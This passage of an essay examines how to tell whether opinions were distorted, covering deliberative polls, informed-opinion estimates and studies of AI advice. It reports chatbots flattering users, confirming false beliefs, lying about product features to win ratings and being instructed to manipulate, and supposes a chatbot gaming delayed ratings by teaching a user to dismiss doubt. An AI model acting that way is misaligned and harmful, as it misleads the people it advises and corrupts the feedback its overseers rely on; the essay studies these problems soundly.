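The real costs may be lower than that. More than four-fifths of the sellers who answered Sovern's question about costs said that the right to cancel had cost them little or nothing. Cancellation rights might also discourage bad selling, even if hardly anyone used them. In Marketplace's *Cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), Sovern said that the low number of cancellations could mean that businesses were offering better deals, or that the right was doing no good. The second seems more likely, because cancellations are so rare that an unscrupulous seller has little to fear from them.

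Omri Ben-Shahar and Eric Posner made a different economic argument in 2011 that has little to do with pressure. A buyer often learns what a product is worth to her only by trying it, but the product loses value while she does. Suppose a coat costs a shop 50 euros and a buyer finds that it is worth only 10 euros to her. If a returned coat loses 15 euros of its value, the shop gets back a coat worth 35 euros, so a return is worthwhile. If it loses 45 euros, the shop gets back a coat worth only 5 euros, so it would be better for her to keep it. This helps explain why the European right excludes made-to-order goods and fresh food. But a woman who returns a coat because it doesn't fit has not been exploited. Online returns of this sort are therefore poor evidence for the endorsement test, however common they are.

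Horst Eidenmüller, also writing in 2011, thought the case for a mandatory right depends on how the sale took place. Online sellers could offer one price with a right to withdraw and a lower price without it. Buyers who seldom return anything would then not have to pay for the returns of those who order five dresses and keep one. He considered a mandatory right easier to justify for doorstep sales, where surprise or pressure may have distorted what the buyer wants.

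A salesman who can talk someone into buying a $9,000 kitchen can probably also talk her into waiving her right to cancel. One business in Sovern's survey told customers they could waive the right if they wanted the work to start immediately.

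## Deliberative polls and estimates of informed opinion

Unlike a cooling-off period, which only gives people time to think again, a deliberative poll gives them new information and other people to argue with. Organizers survey a random sample of the public, let the participants study and discuss the issues, and then survey them again. The political scientist James Fishkin proposed the method in 1988 to find out what the public would think if it had a proper chance to consider a question. A cheaper alternative is to predict statistically what people would think if they knew more.

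Both methods try to approximate an idealization. Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, call it a person's full-consideration attitude, the one she would hold with unlimited information and reflection. On a scale from 0 to 1, let A be her present attitude and A* her full-consideration attitude. They define the appropriateness of her present attitude as

1 − |A − A*|.

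If the woman who watched the campaign video supports mandatory prison terms at 0.8 and would support them at 0.5 after full consideration, her attitude scores 0.7. As Luskin and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can observe A*, the attitude a person would hold after full consideration, so this score can't be calculated for a real person. A deliberative poll can only show which way people's attitudes move when they consider an issue under somewhat better conditions.

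### A weekend in Dallas

America in One Room, a national deliberative poll, took place in Dallas in September 2019. As described by Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, it went as follows:

1. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, recruited 526 registered voters from a nationally representative panel.
2. Before seeing any materials, they rated 47 policy proposals from 0 ("strongly oppose") to 10 ("strongly favor").
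3. They received a briefing with the best evidence-based arguments for and against each proposal. Experts with opposing views and a nonpartisan committee had checked it.
4. From Thursday to Sunday they discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13. The moderators had been trained not to reveal their own views.
5. Each group agreed on questions, which its members put to panels of experts who disagreed with one another.
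6. Before leaving, they rated the proposals again in a confidential questionnaire. The groups took no votes and did not try to reach a consensus.

All but three people stayed to the end. A control group of 844 answered the same questions at about the same times but received no briefing and joined no discussions. Its opinions hardly changed, while some of the participants' opinions changed a great deal:

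| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the US | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Keep protecting immigrants who arrived illegally as children | Republicans | 36% | 61% |
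| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 | Democrats | 82% | 59% |

On 26 of the 47 proposals, the parties started on opposite sides, with many members at the ends of the scale. Their average positions moved closer together on 22 of these. Fishkin and colleagues suggest that partisans had mostly heard one side of each argument and moved when they took the other side seriously.

People who began at 0 or 10 also moved, though they could move only toward the middle. Some of them would have given a milder answer the second time even if they had stayed at home. The control group shows how large this effect was, and the participants moved significantly more than the control group did on all 26 proposals.

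Members of the control group were 11 percentage points more likely than participants to have no education beyond high school, and were somewhat more conservative. People who will spend a weekend discussing health care may also be unusually willing to change their minds. The comparison makes it unlikely that news events caused the shifts, but it doesn't show that everyone else would have shifted as much if they had taken part.

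### Ten months later

The participants answered the policy questions again in July 2020. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) combines answers on the 26 polarized proposals into scores from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| Subject | Before | Just after | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
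| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |

Most of the movement had disappeared, and the remaining effects appear to vanish when compared with the control group. Fishkin and colleagues reply that the purpose of a deliberative poll is to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh. That is reasonable if a government wants advice, but the endorsement test now gives two results, one from Sunday afternoon and one from the following July. The participants may have thought further and found Sunday's arguments weaker, or they may have forgotten them and gone back to their usual friends and news channels in the middle of a bitter election campaign. One way to find out would be to have them reread the briefing before the last survey.

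Their voting intentions are harder to explain. In October 2020, 59.5 percent of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3 percent for Donald Trump, compared with 44.6 and 40.8 percent of the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to a "civic awakening", because participants followed the campaign more closely and had more confidence in their own opinions. Participants had already been slightly more liberal, so the researchers used the control group to predict each participant's vote from their views and background in 2019. Participants with policy scores between 3 and 5 still favored Biden more than predicted. The weekend of deliberation may have had a lasting effect on how people intended to vote, even though its effect on their policy opinions faded. Siu's *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters* examines the same question with two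 follow-up surveys after a July 2024 poll of more than 400 young people.

### Predicting informed opinion from a survey

The statistical method needs only an ordinary survey that includes some factual questions about politics. Researchers first estimate how opinions vary with knowledge among people of the same age, income, party and so on. They then predict what each respondent would say if they had the highest knowledge score but were otherwise the same.

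Larry Bartels applied the idea to voting in *Uninformed votes* (1996). He compared actual votes in the presidential elections from 1972 to 1992 with the votes his model predicted for a fully informed public. In *How smart is the American voter?*, Bartels wrote that the actual votes fell "about halfway" between fully informed votes and coin flips. If fully informed voters of some type would choose a candidate 90 percent of the time, halfway to a coin flip would be 70 percent. Other political scientists had argued that poorly informed voters could use shortcuts, such as endorsements, to vote as if they were informed, or that their mistakes would cancel out across millions of votes.

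Scott Althaus applied a similar method in 1998 to policy questions from the American election surveys of 1988 and 1992. He found that ignorance made the public look more progressive on some issues and more conservative on others than it would be if informed.

To see how the prediction works, let k be a person's knowledge score, from 0 to 1, and let v be 1 if a burglar has ever broken into her home and 0 otherwise. Suppose a survey finds that support for mandatory prison terms, on a 100-point scale, follows the equation

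support = 70 − 30k + 20vk.

Among people who know nothing about politics, victims and nonvictims give the same answer. Among those who know more, support is lower, but less so for victims. If everyone in the survey has a score of 0.4 and half of them are victims, the results are:

| Group | Predicted support now (k = 0.4) | Predicted support if fully informed (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Not victims | 58 | 40 |
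| Victims | 66 | 60 |
| Average | 62 | 50 |

The researcher would report that an informed public would be 12 points less favorable to mandatory prison terms.

This assumes that people who learned more would come to think like those who are already informed. But knowledge isn't assigned at random, and the informed nonvictims might have grown up in families that discussed politics and disliked harsh punishment. If that upbringing accounts for 20 points of the 30-point gap between the least and most informed, raising a nonvictim's knowledge score from 0.4 to 1 would lower her support by 6 points instead of 18. Researchers can control for upbringing if they asked about it, but not for differences they didn't measure.

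General ability is probably one such difference. Burnett and McCubbins found in 2020 that people who know more about politics also know more about shopping, sports and the rules of the road. Scores on a political quiz may therefore partly measure how easily people learn. Richard Lau and David Redlawsk ran mock election campaigns in which participants could look up as much as they liked about the candidates. When they looked up more, participants who knew a lot about politics chose better by their own policy preferences, but those who knew little chose worse. A model that gives everybody the top score would not account for this.

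Gilens (2001), in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, used randomized experiments to avoid part of the problem. He gave some people a specific fact, such as the direction in which the crime rate was moving or the share of the federal budget that goes to foreign aid, and compared their opinions with those of people who hadn't received it. These facts affected opinions in ways that measures of general political knowledge did not adequately capture. For example, someone can know which party controls the Senate and still be wrong about whether crime is rising. However, such an experiment shows the effect of learning one fact, not of being fully informed.

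*Knowledge and collective preferences* (Sturgis, 2003) found that the regression method and a deliberative poll gave broadly similar estimates for the same respondents. In both, political awareness strongly affected individual preferences, but many of the changes cancelled out, so average opinion shifted substantially on only a minority of issues. This agreement is reassuring, although the two methods could share a mistake.

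### Whether discussion drives groups to extremes

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long warned that deliberation can make opinions worse. His main concern is group polarization, in which people who already lean one way lean further that way after talking to each other. Sunstein (2000) describes how members grow reluctant to mention facts that contradict the view most of the group seems to hold. *On a Danger of Deliberative Democracy* gives the example of a jury deciding punitive damages against a company whose misconduct seriously injured a small child. Before the jurors talk, the median juror favors $1 million. If most jurors are angry at the company, talking is likely to push that figure up.

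In 2005 David Schkade, Sunstein and Reid Hastie tested this by putting about 60 people in Colorado into small groups, liberals from Boulder with other liberals and conservatives from Colorado Springs with other conservatives. The groups tried to agree on a climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. In private answers afterward, the liberals were generally more liberal than before and the conservatives more conservative, and members of the same group had become more alike. The researchers called the experiment Deliberation Day, after a proposal by Fishkin and Bruce Ackerman for a national day of discussion before elections.

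Fishkin's reply is that deliberative polls avoid the conditions that produce polarization. Their groups are politically mixed, the briefing covers both sides, and nobody has to announce a final opinion or agree with the others. Luskin and colleagues checked 21 deliberative polls, which gave them 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue. (Fishkin is one of the coauthors, so this is not an outsider's audit.) They looked for three distortions:

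- Homogenization is a fall in the spread of opinion within a group, σ₁ − σ₂, where σ is the standard deviation before and after.
- Polarization is movement of the group's average toward the end of the scale it was already nearer. A group that goes from 0.6 to 0.7 scores +0.1, and one that goes from 0.6 to 0.5 scores −0.1.
- Domination is movement toward the initial views of the group's men, or of its richer or better-educated members.

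None of these was strong or routine. On average, the groups became very slightly more alike, moved slightly toward the middle, and moved slightly away from the views of their advantaged members. Under the second measure, a group that goes from 0.6 to 0.1 counts as moderating, even though it ends up more extreme than it began.

Luskin and colleagues interpret the pattern as deliberation undoing outside influences that had pushed people slightly apart. They may be right, but we would see the same pattern if people had become polite. Without knowing A*, we can't tell whether a group that converges has corrected its mistakes or suppressed its disagreements.

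The reply to Sunstein also works less well against a successful persuasion campaign. If the video about the burglary victim has already convinced most voters, a random sample will mostly contain people it convinced. Mixing them by party won't produce a balanced discussion of prison terms, and the briefing may be the only source of arguments on the other side.

### What changes people's minds

Participants read, listen to experts and talk to strangers, and they know in advance that they will. It is unclear how much each of these contributes to changes in their opinions. Fishkin and colleagues cite experiments within earlier deliberative polls in which people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. But in 2003 Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer reported that the 12 members of a citizens' jury on a road through an Australian rainforest changed their views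 mostly while learning about the issue, before their main discussions. Some people may start changing their minds at home, because they read the news more carefully once they expect to defend an opinion in public.

Participants in Dallas also came to like each other more. Democrats' feelings toward Republicans warmed by 13 points on a 100-point scale, and Republicans' feelings toward Democrats by 14. Many participants talked about the experiences of undocumented relatives or acquaintances. A Republican who became friendly with one of these participants over dinner might have softened on deportation because he learned how it affects families, or because he didn't want to disappoint a new friend. Only the first reason looks like the kind of reflection we want, and the questionnaire results don't show which one changed his mind.

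The results also depend on who writes the briefing. More than 90 percent of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group, but a fair moderator can still be working through a slanted list of arguments. A briefing balanced between the two parties can also omit other views. For example, both sides of a briefing on burglary could take prison for granted. Organizers could measure the writers' influence by asking two rival committees to write separate briefings and assigning groups to them at random. Any difference in the groups' final opinions would show how much the result depended on who wrote the briefing.

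### Deliberation with AI

In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the Habermas machine, an AI mediator named after the philosopher. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question. A language model drafts several statements that the group might accept, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system picks the statement that does best in a simulated vote, the members criticize it, and the system writes a revised version. In the study, which used a language model that is now very old, participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and groups were less divided afterward.

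Unlike a deliberative poll, this system looks for wording that people will approve of. That is useful for finding a compromise, but as with training on human approval, people may approve of a statement because it is vague or flattering. The members also never talk to each other, so their convergence is weak evidence of whether someone would keep a manipulated opinion after arguing with somebody who hadn't been manipulated.

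Other projects use software to let more people take part. In early 2025 nearly 8,000 residents of the Kentucky county that includes Bowling Green went online to submit ideas for the county's future and vote on each other's, and AI tools from Google's Jigsaw unit helped summarize the results. The results show where people agree, but nobody asked them to study the ideas and vote again, so the project is closer to an ordinary poll. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2025) examines whether automated deliberation could make voters in general more deliberative, using a large experiment and a follow-up a year later at the midterm elections. Stanford's automated moderator manages the queue of speakers in small video discussions and encourages quiet people to talk, so it has less opportunity to steer anyone than a model that writes the group's conclusions.

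Some deliberative polls have been about AI. In 2023 Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab asked 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to deliberate about chatbots, and in 2025 several other companies joined Meta in backing a forum on AI agents. Who writes the briefing is especially important here, because the sponsors sell the products under discussion.

### From average opinion to one person's judgment

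Republican support for the trade agreement rose from 23 to 62 percent, but that doesn't show that someone had exploited the people who changed their minds. An exploit requires an input that produced the earlier judgment. Many of these people had probably never thought about the agreement, and unfamiliarity isn't an input.

Averages can also hide changes in individual opinions. Suppose 100 people deliberate about prison terms, and support stays at 50 percent. Perhaps nobody changed their mind, or perhaps 20 supporters saw through a misleading video while 20 opponents gave in to a persuasive speaker at their table. The organizers could use the individual questionnaires to distinguish these cases, but they still wouldn't know which changes were improvements. The statistical method reveals even less about individuals, since it predicts the average answer of people with the same characteristics.

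A deliberative poll could test exploitation more directly if the organizers introduced the influence themselves. As in the experiment proposed earlier for a month of reflection, they would show the campaign video to a random half of the participants and then let everyone deliberate. If the gap in opinion between the two halves closed, deliberation would appear to have removed the video's effect.

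However, the two halves can also converge because the people who saw the video persuade the others. To detect this, the organizers need some groups in which everyone has seen the video, some in which nobody has, and some that are mixed. Imagine that the video raises average support for mandatory prison terms from 50 to 70, and that deliberation then has these results:

| Who was in the group | Support before deliberation | Support after deliberation |
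|---|---|---|
| Nobody had seen the video | 50 | 48 |
| Half had seen it | 50 (had not), 70 (had) | 64 (had not), 66 (had) |
| Everybody had seen it | 70 | 72 |

In the mixed groups, people who saw the video pass its influence on to those who didn't. The gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 2, which makes deliberation appear to remove 90 percent of the effect, but people in these groups end up at least 16 points above those who deliberated without anyone who had seen the video. Between the two kinds of unmixed group, the gap grows from 20 points to 24, so deliberation makes the effect stronger.

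The experiment would need many groups, because people in the same group influence each other and their answers aren't fully independent. The effective sample size is the number of participants divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people in each group and ρ is the correlation between their answers. For 520 people in groups of 13, a correlation of only 0.05 reduces the effective sample size to 325. Automated moderators would make it much cheaper to add groups.

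The organizers should also test a second video that makes a sound argument and initially persuades people just as much. As with waiting, a change of mind is evidence of an exploit only if deliberation overturns exploits more often than sound arguments. Deliberation might remove 15 of the 20 points gained by a video that presents a rare kind of burglary as typical, but only 5 of the 20 gained by an accurate account. The organizers can identify the exploit here by checking the facts about burglary, but fact-checking wouldn't help them with two accurate videos that differ only in whose suffering they show.

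## Regret and delayed ratings in AI systems

A deliberative poll requires bringing people together for a weekend, but a company that runs a chatbot already has a record of the advice each person received, and could ask a woman in June what she thinks of the advice she got in March. For now, companies mostly collect ratings much sooner. Users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, for example, can click thumbs-up or thumbs-down during the conversation, often before they have acted on the advice.

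### Signs of regret in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, published by Mrinank Sharma and three colleagues in January 2026, describes the first large-scale search for signs that a chatbot had distorted people's judgment in real use. The researchers took 1,499,397 Claude conversations from one week of December 2025 and analyzed them automatically:

1. A small AI model removed conversations with little bearing on the question, such as requests to fix code. This left 110,233.
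2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated how likely each conversation was to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, from "none" to "severe".
3. Where the risk was at least moderate, the model looked for evidence that the distortion had happened.
4. Software grouped similar conversations and summarized each group, so that the researchers did not have to read private messages.

The paper illustrates the three kinds of distortion with a person deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. Claude could distort her beliefs by convincing her that the forest is worthless scrubland. It could distort her value judgment by pressuring her, without her noticing, to put economic needs above nature. Or she might still value the forest but, short of time, submit a comment written by Claude that doesn't express her view.

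| What Claude might distort | Severe risk, according to Anthropic's summary | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | About 1 in 1,300 | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | About 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | About 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

These percentages amount to about 720 conversations for beliefs and 270 for actions.

To check the risk ratings, a person labeled 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus 4.5's ratings matched 74 percent of these labels exactly and were within one level for 96 percent. The 96 percent figure is weak evidence of accuracy because each scale has only four levels. A classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe".

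The evidence that distortions happened is weaker. The researchers adjusted the model's instructions until its answers matched their own judgment on a handful of real examples, and they found no examples for value judgments. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many obvious ones during their search. But only about 13,000 conversations had a moderate or severe risk of distorted action, so wrongly flagging 2 percent of them would account for all 270 cases. The figure for beliefs is stronger, since about 7,200 conversations had a comparable risk and the model would have had to wrongly flag roughly 10 percent of them to account for all the cases it found.

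### Why the regretful users were regretful

In one group of about 50 conversations, people had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached to love interests, relatives and former partners. Many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". In another group of about 50, people had come to believe elaborate falsehoods, such as that intelligence agencies were watching them. Some had ended relationships or prepared public announcements as a result, and most still believed the falsehoods Claude had confirmed.

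The researchers defined the categories differently, so the results do not show that people tend to regret actions but not beliefs. An action counted as distorted only if the user had taken it because of Claude and then regretted it, resented it or said that it did not reflect their own judgment. This excluded people who were content with the messages they sent, so regret was bound to be common in the group. A value judgment counted only if the user had adopted it from Claude and later disowned it. A belief counted if it was false and the user had clearly adopted it, whether or not they regretted it.

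The researchers thus applied something like the endorsement test to actions and values but used ground truth for beliefs, so only the beliefs could turn out to be false passes. A man who still believes that agents are following him endorses that belief, so we have to know that nobody is following him to know that something went wrong. He may also not have reflected much yet, and could still change his mind. Opus 4.5 had to judge such facts from the transcript alone, which must have been difficult when the question was whether a love interest had hidden feelings.

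Suppose Claude had instead talked him into valuing revenge over forgiveness, and he was happy with the change. Under its instructions, the classifier would have answered "unknown" or treated the change as genuine moral learning. We would therefore expect to find no distorted value judgments if they were rare, or if they were common and people had fully accepted them.

Even people who regret an action will seldom appear in the data. They have to realize the mistake, connect it with Claude's advice, return to the same conversation and say so. Imagine that 1,000 people send a message they will regret. If 300 realize this within a few days, 90 of those return to the conversation, and half of those who return blame the advice, the researchers can find only 45 cases. For this reason, the paper describes its rates as probably a lower bound, although false alarms by the classifier would raise them.

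### What people approve of at the time

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. About 80 percent of all ratings were thumbs-up. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion had a higher share of thumbs-up, whether the risk was to beliefs, values or actions. So did conversations in which someone had adopted a false belief. The share was well below average where Claude had apparently distorted an action or a value judgment, but this is unsurprising because the researchers used regret to help identify those cases.

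People who rate conversations are not typical users, and they rate the whole exchange. A person may also like being told what to do and stand by that preference later. Anthropic points out that users actively asked for such direction, with questions such as "what should I do?", and seldom pushed back.

If developers train on thumbs ratings, they may encourage answers that risk disempowering users. To test this, the researchers wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out such answers, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and picked the answer that scored best with a preference model, which predicts what human raters would like. Choosing this way hardly changed how often Claude gave a disempowering answer, so the preference model was less of a problem than the raw thumbs ratings suggest, but it also did little to discourage these answers.

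Experiments give clearer evidence that people approve of advice that makes their judgment worse. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter people and agree with them too much. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. In each case, the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The 11 models they tested sided with the writer 51 percent of the time on average. (Those models are now old, and Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined in newer versions of Claude.)

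In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in such a conflict and read an AI answer that either supported or criticized them. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The experimenters had told the model to treat the person's behavior as either justified or unjustified.

| Effect of the supportive AI compared with the critical one | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
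|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right (7-point scale) | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends (7-point scale) | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +13% | +13% |

In the experiment with real conflicts, nobody talked to a neutral model, so the gap could come partly from the critical model making people too hard on themselves. We also don't know who was at fault in those conflicts, because the experimenters had only one side's account.

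Participants gave all their ratings before they learned that the experimenters had set the model's stance. Cheng and colleagues suspect that people would like flattery less if they recognized it, much as they stop trusting a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere. The researchers could have tested this by asking for the ratings again after the explanation, or a month later, when some participants might have wished they had apologized.

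### What people click on and what they say they want

Social media companies have long relied on an even cruder measure, engagement, which counts clicks, replies and time spent. In 2023 Smitha Milli and her colleagues compared it with people's stated preferences. For each of several hundred Twitter users, they collected a set of tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm and a set of the newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

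Of the political tweets the algorithm chose, 62 percent expressed anger, compared with 52 percent of the newest political tweets. The algorithm also showed people more hostility toward the other side, which made them feel worse about their political opponents. People did not prefer the political tweets it chose for them. An algorithm can be good at predicting what people will react to without giving them what they say they want.

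Stated preferences have problems of their own. When the researchers ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, there was less anger, but users also saw less from the other side, which risked reinforcing echo chambers. The participants answered on the spot, so we can't tell whether they would stand by those preferences after reflection. A user might say today that she never wants to see an opponent's argument and later be glad she saw one.

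### Rating advice after its consequences

In 2025 Kaiqu Liang and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a way to train AI systems on later judgments without waiting for them. They tested it on a chatbot that advises customers in an online shop. If customers rate the chatbot as soon as the conversation ends, it can get a good rating by telling a customer that a television has the feature she needs, even if it doesn't. In RLHS, a language model playing the customer simulates buying the television and finding out what it can do before rating the advice.

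Chatbots trained on immediate ratings became more popular with customers but served their interests worse. Training on hindsight ratings largely corrected this. In an experiment, human participants advised by the hindsight-trained chatbot were more satisfied once they learned what they had bought and regretted fewer purchases.

A customer's rating depends on what she learns before she gives it. In one version of RLHS, she learns only about the product she bought, while in another she also learns about the products she turned down. The customer who bought the fitted kitchen might be satisfied if she learned only that the oven worked. To judge the sale properly, she would also need to know what other shops charged.

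This method suits shopping because a television either has the feature or doesn't. It is much harder to simulate what the woman who watched the campaign video would think of mandatory prison terms a month later. The simulator would have to predict which values she would hold by then, and its own biases could easily affect the prediction.

### Defining manipulation by its process

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, defines manipulation as persuasion that gets around or weakens a person's ability to reason. Unlike a test based on regret, this definition doesn't depend on whether the person is later glad of the result.

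Nine experiments involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their view of a public policy, an investment or a dietary supplement from 0 to 100. Most then discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro, which had hidden instructions to push them toward one side. In one condition, the model was also told to use manipulative tactics. In another, it was told not to deceive people or invent misinformation. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead.

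Afterward, participants gave their view again and could act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment for a trial of the supplement. The table, calculated from the paper's counts, covers people who started out opposed to the side the model or cards favored.

| Topic | Switched sides: AI told to manipulate | Switched sides: AI with only a hidden goal | Switched sides: information cards |
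|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Investments | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Supplements | 55% | 41% | 46% |

In the policy conversations, an AI judge checked the model's responses for eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3 percent of responses when the model was instructed to use them and in 8.8 percent when it was not. Yet the model changed people's minds about policy almost equally often with and without the instructions, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion. Perhaps most of the persuasion was legitimate, or the list leaves out the tactics that matter. It doesn't include made-up statistics, for example.

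A later verdict might have helped to decide between these explanations, but Akbulut and colleagues report none. They measured beliefs and behavior, and asked people to rate the chatbot, before a debriefing revealed the experiment's purpose. The debriefing ended with a comprehension quiz, which would have been a good time to ask people whether they still held their new view and whether they minded how they had come to hold it.

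Defining manipulation by its process lets developers count tactics in transcripts before they release a model, without following up with users months later. But the tactics can be hard to recognize. The AI judge was right about 95 percent of the time on clear examples, but agreed with human raters only 57 percent of the time on a set chosen to include difficult ones. Laboratory counts may also be a poor guide to real-world use. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the results, King (2026) cautions that behavior in the experiments does not necessarily predict behavior in the real world.

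### How to collect a later verdict

A developer who wanted real delayed ratings would first have to decide when to ask. Someone who sent an angry message may know by the next morning that it was a mistake, while someone who changed careers may need a year. Long delays also make the ratings less useful, because by the time they arrive the developer may have replaced the model that gave the advice.

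People should see the original conversation again before they give a delayed rating, because they may misremember what they asked and what the chatbot told them. They also need any relevant facts that have emerged since then, including what is known about the options they rejected. It helps to ask separately about the decision, the advice and the outcome, because sensible advice can still turn out badly.

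The chatbot that gave the advice should not be the one asking these questions, because it could flatter the person into a good rating or argue with a bad one. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that AI assistants could check in with users from time to time, as people do in human relationships. That could be good for users, but someone with no stake in the answers should collect the ratings.

Many people will never answer. Suppose a chatbot advises 1,000 people on whether to leave their jobs, and 200 reply to a survey three months later. If 30 of them regret following the advice, the regret rate among those who replied is 15 percent. Among all 1,000, it could be anywhere from 3 percent, if none of the others have regrets, to 83 percent, if all of them do. In general, if a share r of people reply and a share q of those have regrets, the overall rate lies between

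rq and rq + (1 − r).

Counting silence as approval would put the rate at the bottom of this range. A better method is to choose 100 of the 800 silent people at random and try hard to reach them, by telephoning and offering payment. If nearly all of them answer and 40 percent have regrets, a reasonable estimate for the whole group is 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 40 = 35 percent.

### Training on the later verdict

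Training a system to earn good delayed ratings gives it an incentive to influence the people who will rate it. The final-reward objective creates the same incentive in Carroll and colleagues' model of changing preferences.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot about leaving his wife, and it could give 100 different answers. Ninety are honest, and six months later he would rate them 70 out of 100 on average, and none above 80. Eight flatter him, and by then he would see through them and rate them 50. The other two teach him to treat any later doubt as cowardice, and he would rate them 90. The delayed ratings correctly place the honest answers above the flattering ones, and they are badly wrong about only two of the 100 answers. But training on these ratings favors the highest-rated answers, so the chatbot would learn to give one of those two.

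A system trained on delayed ratings could learn subtle ways to raise them, even if nobody intended it to. It might encourage people to write down their reasons for a decision, which can make them more attached to it. It might favor choices whose alternatives they will never hear about, or warn them that their friends won't understand. If only people who reply affect the rating, the system could also benefit from advice that leaves dissatisfied people too embarrassed to reply.

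Developers can reduce this incentive by keeping delayed ratings out of training and using them only to check finished models. For example, Claude's constitution requires it to guess which kinds of reliance people would endorse on reflection, and Anthropic could ask those people months later whether Claude guessed correctly. Some of the incentive would remain if Anthropic kept discarding models that did badly on the check, but much less than if it trained models on the ratings.

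They could also ask people in similar marriages who have never talked to the chatbot to read the man's conversation, learn what happened afterward and rate the advice. If people who received such advice approve of it far more than these outsiders do, the advice itself may have led them to approve. But the outsiders could be wrong instead, since they have never met the man's wife.
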